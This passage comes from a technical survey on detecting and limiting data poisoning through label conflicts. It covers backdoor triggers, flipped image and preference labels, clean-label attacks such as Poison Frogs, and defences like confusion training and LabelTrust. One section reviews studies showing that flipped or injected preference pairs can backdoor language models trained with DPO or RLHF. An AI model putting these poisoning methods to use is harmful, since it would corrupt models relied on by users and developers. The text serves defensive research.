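The audit could have discarded less good data if the defender had known where to stop. Catching 90% of the flips in the truck attack would have meant losing only 69 correctly labelled images, compared with 8,555 for SPECTRE. In the dog attack it would have meant losing 2,082, while SPECTRE never reached 90% even after deleting half of every class. But finding the 90% point requires knowing which labels are flipped. SPECTRE also becomes roughly competitive on the dog attack when given the attacker's target class.

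### When the better score leaves the worse model

Dey and Islam also tested confident learning, using out-of-sample probabilities from the same DINOv2 features. On the dog-to-cat attack, confident learning had an AUROC of 0.959, slightly better than the prototype audit's 0.951. But when each method deleted the same number of images, attack success after retraining was 67.3% with confident learning and 25.7% with the prototype audit. Confident learning also had the higher AUROC on a car-to-truck attack, but attack success after retraining was again more than twice as high as with the prototype audit.

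Deletion removes only the top-ranked examples, so AUPRC is the better guide for choosing a method. Confident learning scored 0.353 and the prototype audit scored 0.727, so choosing by AUPRC would have correctly favored the prototype audit here.

A higher AUPRC didn't always mean lower attack success either. A refined version of the neighbour test scored better than the original on both measures in both attacks, yet attack success after retraining rose from 8.6% to 11.4% for trucks and from 53.6% to 56.9% for dogs. These gaps are small, and results for the prototype audit varied by about 2.5 points between training runs, so chance could explain them. The result for confident learning is much too large to be explained by chance. A team choosing between checks should compare retrained models if it can, though it can measure attack success only for attacks it has simulated itself.

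### Attackers who know the check

An attacker who knows how a defender scores labels can choose flips that score well. Dey and Islam simulated this by giving the attacker the defender's scoring code. The prototype audit, which had the best AUPRC in the earlier tests, found almost none of these flips, while the cruder neighbour test found more than half. The neighbour test's score can take only 21 values, which seems to give an attacker less information to use when choosing flips.

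Switching to a score that the attacker hadn't prepared for didn't clearly help. In one case it found considerably more of the flips, but the retrained models were about equally safe. Beyond a certain point, deleting more flips no longer reduced attack success.

Still, hiding the flips made the attack much weaker. In the dog attack, the hidden flips had a success rate of 14–24% after deletion, and only four or five points higher without any defence, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary attack. A check can therefore be useful even when it finds few flips, because it forces the attacker to use weaker ones. A more capable attacker might do better, since this one chose only which labels to flip and didn't redesign the attack around the check.

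For some pairs of classes, an attacker can't relabel any image without it standing out from its neighbours. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class could be given another class's label without conflicting with most of their neighbours. The count was zero for trucks labelled "deer" and 265 for dogs labelled "cat". The audit removed the attack on the pair with a count of zero, but the attack still succeeded about 24–25% of the time on the three other pairs tested, whose counts ranged from 72 to 265.

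This pattern is plausible, but there is little evidence that it holds as a rule. Of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, 29 have a count of zero, and the study tested one of them. Computing the count also requires clean labels, so a defender can't use it to screen a suspect dataset. The study covers one dataset, one network design, one attack size and one working trigger. A second trigger reached only 32.4% success, compared with a published 99.9%, so Dey and Islam drew no conclusions from it.

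### Labels that the defender cannot see

In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send only the updated model to a central server. The server never receives the examples or their labels, so it can't check them one by one. A malicious client can flip all its labels and then follow the training procedure correctly.

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) has each client test the current shared model against its own local labels and report the accuracy. A client with many flipped labels should report low accuracy, because a model shaped mainly by honest clients will disagree with those labels. The server lowers its trust in clients with below-average accuracy, gives their updates less weight, and excludes a client after six rounds of very low trust.

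In the tests, 40% of clients had swapped the labels of paired classes, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. On handwritten digits divided randomly among the clients, average accuracy over the training rounds was 52% with plain averaging of the updates and 97% with AntiFLipper. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 47% and 70%. Several existing defences did about as well, and AntiFLipper's main advantage was speed. On CIFAR-10, the server took 48 milliseconds to combine the updates with AntiFLipper and 355 with the most accurate alternative.

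The scheme relies on malicious clients reporting their accuracy truthfully. A client that invents an average figure avoids any penalty, so Rahman and colleagues assume that protected software makes the measurement. They claim no protection against clients that flip only some labels or coordinate to stay near the threshold. An honest client with unusual data could also repeatedly report low accuracy and be excluded. The tests measured the shared model's accuracy but not how many of the excluded clients were malicious.

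### Flipped preferences

Developers of language models often train them on human preferences. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and that choice is the given label. A reward model, trained to predict such choices, gives each answer a score *r*. The usual formula turns the scores into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the annotator chose A, but A scores 1 and B scores 4, the reward model gives the label a probability of about 0.05. This is a label conflict, and an attacker can create one just by swapping "better" and "worse". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but the language model's own probabilities give a comparable score.

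Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use these conflicts to correct labels during training. Each pair gets a reliability weight *w* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, then

probability of the recorded label = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *p*)

With *w* = 1, training uses the label as given. With *w* = ½, the probability is always ½ and the pair has no effect, and with *w* = 0, training treats the label as reversed. The method keeps *w* at exactly 1 when the model agrees with the label or disagrees only mildly, and lowers it as the disagreement grows. In tests with 10–30% of labels flipped, the fine-tuned model's win rate did not fall as the number of flips increased, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Robustness to flipped labels can't explain the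 advantage over DPO on clean labels, so the weights probably helped in some other way too, perhaps by discounting doubtful labels in the supposedly clean data.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect from one annotation. Suppose the defender knows that 75% of honest annotators would prefer A. If flipped and honest labels were equally common, the best possible test would still misjudge 25% of such pairs, because an honest annotator chooses B a quarter of the time. If 99% would prefer A, the error is 1%. To find every flip in a dataset of *n* pairs, honest annotators must favor one response by odds of about *n* to 1 on each pair. With 60,000 pairs, this means that only about one honest annotator in 60,000 could disagree with the majority on any given pair.

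Flipped labels are usually rarer than unflipped ones, which makes a label that contradicts a model's weak preference even less informative. If someone has flipped 5% of the labels at random, a label that contradicts a 75% preference has only a 14% chance of being a flip, while one that contradicts a 99% preference has an 84% chance.

The method's guarantee assumes that the first fit, an ordinary DPO run on the suspect labels, points in roughly the right direction. An attacker who shifts that fit far enough could make the method keep the flipped labels and reverse the honest ones.

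In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analysed attacks that flip preference labels to steer DPO towards a chosen behaviour. For a simplified type of model, they proved that an attack needs a minimum number of flips to succeed, and that this minimum rises with how strongly the clean data pull the model away from that behaviour. Making enough flips doesn't guarantee success, since the available pairs may not push the model in the direction the attacker needs.

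Most filters for preference data were designed for honest mistakes. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, includes three kinds, each of which can remove or reverse the suspect labels. One trains eight reward models on the dataset under test, averages the gap between the two answers' scores, and treats the pairs with the smallest gaps as mislabelled. Another takes a vote among publicly available reward models, and the third asks a general language model to score both answers.

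The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the first of these filters would be the most vulnerable to deliberate flips, because its models are trained on the same labels they are used to check. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also warns that reward models tend to memorise errors in their training data. Public reward models avoid this problem if they weren't trained on the same dataset.

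Independent models disagree with many labels in data that nobody is known to have attacked. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports a non-negligible number of pairs in public datasets for which an independent reward model gave the rejected answer the higher score. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a dataset based on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference collection. The prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The preferred answer began with the correct number, 13, but continued with a long series of irrelevant and partly wrong problems and solutions. The model's confidence in that label was about 0.037. The label is probably a mistake, and there is no sign that anyone planted it.

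Reversing a label because one model disputes it can be only slightly more reliable than chance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people who checked its filtering agreed with only 57% of the reversals made with a single older reward model. When two stronger models were combined, people agreed with 92% of the reversals and with 86% of the labels left alone. These figures come from ordinary curation, so they don't show how well the pair of models would perform against an attacker.

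Experiments with deliberate poisoning have been less encouraging. *SAFER* (2025) cites an earlier finding that adding as little as 0.5% poisoned preference data can plant a backdoor in a model trained with DPO. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), attackers inserted their own preference pairs, which proved hard to detect. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data helped, presumably because the poison then reached only one of them.

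One of the first attacks of this kind, described in *RLHFPoison* (2023), flipped 5% of the preferences so that the model would write longer answers. The researchers then tried the simplest label check, removing the 5% of training examples with the highest loss. This countered the attack by making answers shorter again, but the model also produced more harmful content. The filter had probably removed unaltered examples that were hard to learn and that taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

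### Limiting the damage without finding the flips

Since some flips can't be found, a defender can try to limit their harm. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that at most *K* labels are flipped and remove the *K* pairs where a flip would have the largest effect. In their simplified model, this effect depends only on how different the two answers are, so the defender can calculate it before training and without looking at the label. A softer version keeps those *K* pairs but gives them less weight.

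They tested this on 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far the trained model's behaviour differed from that of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest effects, removing them cut the difference from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker chose flips to steer the model towards a particular target, removal cut the difference only from 0.130 to 0.118. In that case, both the defended and the undefended model also had an extra penalty for moving far from their starting point.

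The defender has to guess *K*. The guarantee doesn't hold if the guess is too low, but guessing too high discards good data. At 30%, the method discards 48,000 pairs, many of which had not been flipped. In further tests with smaller attacks, the defence sometimes did more harm than the flips.

Certified training can guarantee that the model's prediction for a particular input would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a given number of training labels. A common way to get this guarantee, called a certificate, is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each, and take a majority vote. Each flipped label is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose that 100 classifiers vote and "malicious" beats "benign" by 75 to 25. Each changed vote narrows the lead by two, so flipping 24 labels can't change the result, whichever labels the attacker picks.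 The division must not depend on the labels, or the attacker could also influence how the data is divided.

This calculation assumes that a single flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each classifier can withstand. Suppose that ten classifiers vote 7 to 3 and a tie goes to the original winner. The attacker must change three votes, so the simple certificate covers two flips. If each of the seven classifiers needs at least 20 flips before it changes its vote, the attacker needs at least 60, and the certificate covers 59.

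On CIFAR-10, this allowed an ensemble with only 10 parts to withstand up to 26.5% more label flips, at the median, than the older method certified with 1,000 parts, and with far fewer classifiers to train. The exact calculation applies to an idealised neural network of infinite width, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use a looser method for networks of ordinary size.

A certificate shows only that a limited number of label flips wouldn't have changed the prediction, which could still be wrong. A certificate that covers 59 flips doesn't cover an attack like FLIP, which used 1,500.

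Another option is adversarial training, in which the defender perturbs examples during training so that the model learns to cope with an attack. Bal and colleagues proposed a version for poisoned labels in 2025. Unlike a certificate, it has no formal guarantee, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that defences based on adversarial training or data cleaning have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

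## Inputs altered while the label stays correct

An attacker can also cause a label conflict by changing only the input. Suppose someone alters ransomware until a company's detector rates it 98% likely to be harmless and lets it through. Later, an analyst traces the damage to the file and labels it "malicious". The label is right, but its self-confidence is only 0.02, so a label check puts the file near the top of the review queue.

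This file is an adversarial example in a labelled log. A script that changes labels to match confident predictions would mark it "benign", and the company would train its next detector to treat the altered ransomware as harmless, extending an attack that had fooled only one version. Deleting the file would do less harm, but it would discard an example that could help train the next detector to recognise the alteration.

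Retraining makes this a practical problem. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) that intrusion detectors need regular retraining because software and attacks change. Files altered by an attacker and files that are just new both look unfamiliar to the old model, so a team collecting new examples can easily collect the attacker's too.

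Reversing labels at high confidence worked well for Nahum and colleagues, but nobody was attacking their datasets. If someone is trying to evade the model, some of its most confident conflicts will be with correct labels.

### Why high confidence is no protection

Good calibration on ordinary inputs doesn't help when an attacker searches for inputs that the model gets wrong. A simple detector might add up small contributions from many features to get the log odds that a file is harmless. A file with log odds of −5 has a 0.7% probability of being harmless. If an attacker can make 100 small changes that each add 0.1, the log odds rise to +5 and the probability to 99.3%. The detector may still be perfectly calibrated on a random sample of files, because the sample is unlikely to contain the altered file.

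The attacker can also choose where to stop. If the company flags conflicts at a confidence of 0.9, the attacker can stop at log odds of +2, a probability of 0.88, which is enough to get the file through without raising a flag.

### Checking the input

A second model helps if it is likely to make different mistakes. In a made-up example, the first model produces 200 conflicts, half of them label errors and half adversarial examples with correct labels. A second model, built on different features, also disagrees with the label on 95 of the label errors but on only 30 of the adversarial examples. The label is then wrong in 76% of the cases where both models disagree with it, and right in 93% of the cases where the second model agrees with it. The benefit shrinks if the attacker has prepared for both models.

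*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses this idea to look for triggers in training data. It examines both the suspect model and CLIP, a separately trained model that links images with text. The paper also tests the defence against attackers who know about it. One attack hid a random half of the trigger's 16 patches and varied how faint the trigger was. Many of its samples escaped detection, but most of these had a weak trigger, and the defence caught most of the samples with a strong one.

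Another check is to alter the input slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Yudin and colleagues add random noise to a sample many times, at several strengths, and record the average score that the model gives to "malware" at each strength. A move from −4 without noise to +2 with noise is a 150% change. They expect the largest change in samples that contain a backdoor trigger, because noise can destroy the trigger. Clean but unfamiliar samples should change less, and ordinary samples least. The noise must be strong enough to break the trigger without disturbing every prediction. They tried the method on a network intrusion detector and an Android malware detector, both already poisoned, and describe the results as preliminary.

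Many such detectors fail once an attacker takes them into account. Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, note this weakness and cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Their own detector is weak evidence of progress, because they tested it on images from the fast gradient sign method, an early and simple attack, and report no clear detection rate and no test against an attacker who knew about the detector. They do show how much damage small changes can cause, since the overlap between the regions that a vision model marked before and after the attack fell from 1.00 to 0.10 as the attack grew stronger.

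TRACE, the method in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), does better against informed attackers. It looks for triggers in images given to models that locate objects. Attackers with full knowledge of TRACE could partly evade it, but their attacks were then much less effective, as happened with the hidden label flips.

For images, a person can often check the label by looking. An adversarial change is usually too small to notice, so a reviewer sees an ordinary stop sign labelled "stop sign" and confirms the label. It makes sense to hide the model's prediction from the reviewer, as Nahum and colleagues did, so that a confidence of 98% doesn't influence the answer. Malware labels are harder to check because an analyst may have to run the file or take it apart.

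### Checking predictions in live traffic

In live traffic, the deployed model's own prediction can take the place of the missing given label. The question is then whether the input resembles known examples of the class that the model has predicted. Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko (2024), in *Verify your Labels! Trustworthy Predictions and Datasets via Confidence Scores*, built a tool called LabelTrust that answers this question for dataset labels and live predictions alike. It works in six steps:

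1. An expert picks a few examples of each class and checks that their labels are right and that they contain no trigger. These are the references.
2. LabelTrust combines the references into pairs and marks each pair 1 if both examples have the same class and 0 if they don't. From 100 images of handwritten digits, Krauß and colleagues made 60,000 pairs.
3. It trains a Siamese network on the pairs. Two identical copies of a network each turn one image into a list of 256 numbers, and a small final network compares the lists and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1.
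4. To check a new input, LabelTrust pairs it with every reference for the claimed class, which is either the given label or the deployed model's prediction.
5. The average of the similarity scores is the confidence score for that claim.
6. An expert examines inputs that score below a threshold. Good examples among them can join the references, and the network then trains again.

The average in step 5 can mislead when a class contains very different things. If five references for "benign" are office programs and five are games, a game might score close to 1 against the games and close to 0 against the office programs, averaging about 0.5. Krauß and colleagues recommend splitting such a class into subclasses or adding references.

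They tested LabelTrust on three sets of images, with a patch of pixels as the trigger. For thresholds of 0.5 and 0.01, the table shows how often LabelTrust rejected correct labels and how often it rejected the attacker's class for images containing the trigger.

| Images | References per class | Correct labels rejected, 0.5 | Correct labels rejected, 0.01 | Triggered images rejected, 0.5 | Triggered images rejected, 0.01 |
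|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 55.2% | 29.9% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 21.5% | 13.8% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 20 | 12.9% | 6.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 10 | 30.4% | 14.7% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Colour photographs of scenes | 10 | 49.7% | 30.4% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

Detection is excellent throughout, but the false alarms would be a serious burden in live use. Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs a day, ten of which contain a trigger. Even in the best row of the table, at the lower threshold, LabelTrust would reject all ten along with about 660 correct predictions, so only 1.5% of its alarms would be attacks. On the colour photographs, it would reject about 3,000 correct predictions. The references were correct examples chosen at random, and a careful expert might choose better ones.

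In another test, Krauß and colleagues looked only at wrong predictions. Those caused by the trigger scored 0.005 on average, compared with 0.30 for the model's ordinary mistakes on digits. LabelTrust is therefore better at detecting this attack than at detecting ordinary mistakes.

### What the cleaning test involved

Krauß and colleagues also used LabelTrust to clean 60,000 training images of digits, of which 5,625 contained a trigger and a false label. They set a strict threshold of 0.99 and started with ten references per class. LabelTrust rejected 22,283 images, including all but nine of the poisoned ones, so about a quarter of the rejected images were poisoned. They then ran five more rounds, adding five references per class in each. In the last round, LabelTrust rejected 5,615 poisoned images and 4,366 good ones, 9,981 in total.

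The paper gives the expert's workload as 350 images, which it reports as 0.0058% of the dataset. The correct share of the 60,000 images is 0.58%, a hundred times as much. The 350 images are only the final references, 35 for each of ten classes. An expert would also have to look at some poisoned images while searching the rejected ones for good examples to add. The count also applies only if the team discards the 9,981 rejected images without reviewing them. Reviewing them too would mean opening about 17% of the dataset, which is still far less than all of it.

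Missing a handful of poisoned images turned out to matter. Krauß and colleagues retrained a classifier on the accepted images after every round and measured how often the trigger still worked:

| Round | Poisoned images missed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 9 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 17 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 37 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 34 | 20.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 6.8% |

In the second round, LabelTrust caught 99.3% of the poisoned images, but the 37 that remained among the 47,202 accepted images were enough to make the trigger work half the time. Adding references made the result worse before it got better, so a team shouldn't assume that each round improves it.

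LabelTrust depends on clean references. If an expert approves an image without noticing its trigger, the Siamese network may learn to accept that trigger as a feature of the class. Krauß and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about LabelTrust. They argue that such an attacker couldn't adapt without access to the references or the network. This seems too optimistic, since an attacker could train a similar network on similar images and test attacks against it.

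### Clean-label poisoning

LabelTrust caught only 4.6% of the poisoned images when the attacker added a trigger to training images without making their labels wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Madry published this attack in 2019. In an example from Krauß and colleagues, the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures of birds, which keep the label "bird". The classifier learns to associate the trigger with birds, so it also labels a dog with the trigger "bird".

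A poisoned training picture of a bird still resembles the references for "bird", so LabelTrust is unlikely to reject it. In live use, the attacker has to add the trigger to a picture of something else, such as a dog, which doesn't resemble those references. LabelTrust rejected about 99% of the false predictions in that setting. A team that can't find this poison in its training data may therefore still be able to stop the attack in live use.

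An earlier clean-label attack needs no trigger at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), showed how to make a classifier get one particular input wrong without ever altering that input. Suppose the attacker wants a certain photograph of an aeroplane, the target *t*, to be classified as a frog. The attacker takes a photograph of a frog, the base *b*, and searches for an image *x* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

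‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *f* gives the features that the network computes just before its final layer. The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the aeroplane, and the second keeps the image looking like the original frog. A larger β makes the image more convincing to a person. Anyone who labels the image will correctly call it a frog, so the attacker only has to leave it where a data collector will find it.

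When the network trains on this image, it moves the boundary between the classes so that the poisoned frog falls on the frog side. The aeroplane has almost the same features, so it ends up on that side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack by retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 images of each class plus one poisoned image. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried. The retrained network's median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%, and its accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 points on average. If somebody later gave the target its correct label, a check based on this network would flag that label as wrong with high confidence. Testing the target for noise or triggers wouldn't reveal the problem, because nobody has altered the image.

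The perfect success rate is partly due to an easy setting. Only the last layer was trained, and it had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, so it was certain to fit the poisoned image. When all the layers could change, the network learned to give the poisoned frog the features of a frog, and the aeroplane stayed where it was in feature space. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

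### When comparing neighbours still worked

The poisoned frog has a correct label, but Shafahi and colleagues note that a clean network, which hasn't trained on the frog, would classify it as an aeroplane. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this conflict to detect such images. They compared each training image with its *k* nearest neighbours in the feature space of a network trained only on clean data, and removed the image if its label was not the most common one among those neighbours.

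*k* matters because poisoned images can be one another's neighbours. If five poisoned frogs are placed around one aeroplane, each has up to four other poisoned frogs nearby. These could outvote the aeroplanes when *k* = 3, but they make up at most four of the neighbours when *k* = 50. In general, *k* should be more than twice the number of poisoned images. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues suggest setting *k* to between one and two times the size of the largest class.

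On CIFAR-10, this test removed 799 of 800 images made with the method of Shafahi and colleagues, and 0.6% of the clean images. A later version of the attack surrounds the target with poisoned images and also works on networks that the attacker hasn't seen. The test removed all 510 of those images, along with 4.3% of the clean ones. None of the attacks succeeded afterwards. When the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes, there were too few correct neighbours to outvote the poisoned images. Copying that class's images until the classes were equal in size solved the problem.

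These results come from tests of two older attacks, both of which moved images close to another class in feature space. Peri and colleagues acknowledged that the defence might be less effective against attacks that don't do this, and called for more adaptive attacks. For example, a bird image with a small trigger added can stay close to other bird images, in which case its neighbours support its label.

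Later work on backdoors found that other methods based on a network's features could miss every poisoned image in an attack. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested activation clustering, which looks for separate groups within each class. The method found none of the poisoned images in the attack by Turner and colleagues on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE found all of those, but none of the poisoned images in four of the nine attacks on a set of traffic signs. In some of these attacks, which were designed to defeat such methods, the attacker adds the trigger to extra images and leaves their labels correct. The trigger then no longer guarantees the attacker's class, and the poisoned images don't form a separate group. Qi and colleagues did not rerun the test by Peri and colleagues, whose network had never seen the poison, so their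 results don't contradict its success against the older attacks.

### When agreement is the warning sign

A label check can miss a backdoor even when the labels are plainly wrong. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 150 photographs of trucks and labels them "deer". A model that was never trained on the trigger predicts "truck", which conflicts with the label. But once a model has learned to associate the trigger with "deer", it predicts "deer", which matches the label.

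Out-of-sample predictions don't solve this, because each classifier can learn the trigger from the photographs in the other folds. Some defences look for examples that the model fits unusually quickly or predicts with unusually high confidence, because a trigger is often easier to learn than the real difference between a truck and a deer. But Qi and colleagues found that one such defence failed against several attacks with less obvious triggers.

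Qi and colleagues instead make it hard for the model to agree with anything except a backdoor. Their method, confusion training, needs a small set of examples known to be free of triggers:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset in the usual way, so that it learns the backdoor if there is one.
2. Continue training on batches of the suspect data with their given labels, mixed with batches of the clean examples with random wrong labels.
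3. Give the wrongly labelled batches more weight, so that the model loses its ability to recognise ordinary trucks and deer.
4. Flag each example in the suspect dataset if the model's prediction still matches the given label.

The combined loss is

loss = (1/λ) × loss on the suspect batch + ((λ − 1)/λ) × loss on the wrongly labelled batch

If λ is 10, for example, the wrong labels have 90% of the weight. They contradict what the model has learned about ordinary images, but none of those images contains the trigger, so the model still associates the trigger with "deer". As a result, the model misclassifies most ordinary images but still predicts "deer" for a truck image that contains the trigger and is labelled "deer".

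The random labels change in every round of training, because the model could otherwise memorise them and fit every example. They also never include the correct class. With ten classes, random predictions would match 10% of the labels by chance, and excluding the correct class lowers the rate for clean images further. Qi and colleagues repeat the procedure several times, each time dropping the examples that the model fits worst, so that poisoned examples make up a growing share of the rest. They then work out which class the attacker is probably targeting and flag only examples with that label. The clean examples don't need labels, since the model from the first step can supply good enough ones.

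### Results of confusion training

Qi and colleagues tested the method against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on the traffic signs. In every case, it flagged at least 94% of the poisoned images and at most 3.5% of the clean ones. After they removed the flagged images and retrained, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. The table shows some of the harder cases, including tests on malware and two attacks chosen to exploit weaknesses of the method.

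| Attack | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples flagged | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels (Turner and colleagues) | 100% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, faint trigger, some triggered images correctly labelled | 96.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Windows malware, trigger limited to editable features | 99.8% | 3.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger moves every class to the next one | 86.6% | 2.2% | 5.7% |
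| CIFAR-10, rotated image as the trigger | 83.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% |

Yudin and colleagues explain that the malware attack puts the trigger only in harmless files, whose "benign" labels are correct, so that malware with the same trigger later passes as harmless. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. The dataset had 600,000 files, 1% of them poisoned. At the rates in the table, confusion training would find nearly all 6,000 poisoned files but also flag about 18,000 clean ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged files would be poisoned. It still flagged 4% of the files when there was no attack, so an analyst can't conclude from the flags alone that anyone has planted a backdoor.

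The method also depends on having enough clean examples and a suitable model. Qi and colleagues normally used 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10. With only 250, the method wrongly flagged up to 21% of the clean images, and it found 84% of the poisoned ones in the hardest case. It worked reliably with two of the four network designs they tried but often failed with the other two, which are harder to train.

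The last two rows of the table are the closest to a test against an informed attacker. In one, the attacker's target class depends on the image's real class, so disrupting normal recognition should also disrupt the backdoor. In the other, the trigger is a rotation, which adds no unusual pattern. Both attacks reduced detection without defeating the method. Qi and colleagues ran these tests themselves and caution that the method has no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks are possible.

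Another approach is to keep the model from learning the backdoor, without first identifying every poisoned example. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) separates backdoor learning from ordinary learning by using different branches of the network. In a CIFAR-10 test, the attacker tried to make poisoned images produce the same features as clean ones. The defence cut attack success from 80.8% to 1.9%. It also raised accuracy on ordinary images from 75.6% to 90.0%, which shows that hiding the poison had made the undefended model worse.

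Confusion training tests for patterns that the model can still learn after normal recognition has broken down. It should therefore miss accidental label errors, and probably label-only backdoors too, since neither puts a trigger in the training images. It might also flag patterns that nobody planted. For example, if the clean set contained none of the identification codes found on "handwritten" pages in RVL-CDIP, the model could still learn the link between those codes and the label, as it does with a trigger.

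## How flags reach human analysts

When a classifier flags a file that someone submitted as "benign", the team has to decide what happens to the file until a person can look at it, and what that person should see. A sensible route has five steps:

1. Hold the file out of the next training run, without deleting it or changing its label.
2. Attach the evidence: the file, its given label and the source of that label, the prediction and its calibrated confidence, the most similar files with their labels, and the contributor's history.
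3. Rank the flag against the others in the review queue.
4. Review the file and choose an action.
5. Record the decision, who made it and why.

Holding a file out of training is easy to undo. In the invented collection of 100,000 files, a threshold of 0.9 would hold back 2,259 files, including 979 with correct labels. Losing those 979 would do little harm to training unless they are all of one kind. If the old model misclassifies a new malware family, that family could stay out of training for months, so each held file needs a review deadline.

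Some of the evidence can mislead analysts. Five similar files labelled "benign" are weak support for the label if one account submitted all five. The contributor's history is relevant to whether there was tampering, but it could prejudice a reviewer who only has to classify the file.

The record should keep the original label alongside the new one. If an account later turns out to be hostile, the team can then find every file it supplied and every decision that relied on those files.

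### Two questions for two reviewers

A domain expert decides which label is right, and a security analyst decides whether anyone tampered with the label or the file. Their answers combine like this:

| | No tampering | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Given label is wrong | Label error | Label flip, or an altered file that fooled the antivirus products supplying the label |
| Given label is right | Model error | Altered input, such as an adversarial example |

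The second question takes more work, because the analyst may need account logs, submission times and earlier copies of the file. If security staff investigated all 2,259 flags in the collection, they would examine about 28 files for every label flip. If experts reviewed the flags first and sent security only the 1,280 wrong labels, the figure would fall to 16, but security staff would never see an adversarial example with a correct label. It seems better for experts to send them wrong labels that show the group patterns described earlier, along with correctly labeled files that the model got confidently wrong for no obvious reason.

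### Choosing an action

| Action | When it is reasonably safe | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | An expert confirms it without seeing the prediction, and the file shows no sign of alteration | A file with a hidden trigger can have a correct label |
| Change the label | The expert can name the right class from evidence in the file | A wrong correction teaches the next model the old model's mistake |
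| Remove the example | No class fits, or someone has altered the file, and plenty of similar examples remain | An attacker can provoke conflicts to get good examples deleted |
| Mark it as ambiguous | Qualified reviewers still disagree after discussing it | Rare and difficult cases disappear from training |
| Investigate the source | Several wrong labels share a contributor, tool or period | An honest contributor comes under suspicion |

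Marking examples as ambiguous works well when there are few of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH*, combined 13 public collections of "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend AI agents. Thirty-four skills had a malicious label in one collection and a benign label in another. Wang and colleagues left all 34 out of the main benchmark, kept them for checking consistency, and didn't let any automatic method choose between the labels. They lost less than 0.5% of their 7,539 distinct malicious skills this way. The same policy would exclude a much larger share of the RVL-CDIP test pages, where reviewers found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or impossible to settle.

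They also required more than a clean security scan to count a skill as benign. They kept only 2,251 of 48,217 benign candidates for the main pool and set the rest aside because the evidence was too weak or the skill was unavailable.

An automatic judge would have settled the conflicts poorly. The study's best learned detector caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from collections it had not trained on, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. A team using this detector to check labels would get a conflict on most of the correct "benign" labels from each new source.

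### Ordering the queue

The simplest order puts the lowest label-quality scores first. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, refined this by also considering how much work each example would take. An ambiguous image may need several opinions before one label wins, so they moved such images down the queue. For an example with one label, their score is

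priority = −log *p*(*y*) − *H*

where *H* = −Σ *p*(*k*) log *p*(*k*) is the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes. Suppose the model gives the labels of two photographs a probability of 0.05 each. If it gives one other class the remaining 0.95, the priority is 2.80. If it divides the 0.95 equally among three classes, the priority is 1.75, so the first photograph gets reviewed sooner.

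With two classes, the entropy term doesn't change the order of the conflicts, because once the given label's probability is below 0.5, a lower probability always means a higher priority. This may be why Bernhardt and colleagues found the term mattered less in two-class chest X-ray classification.

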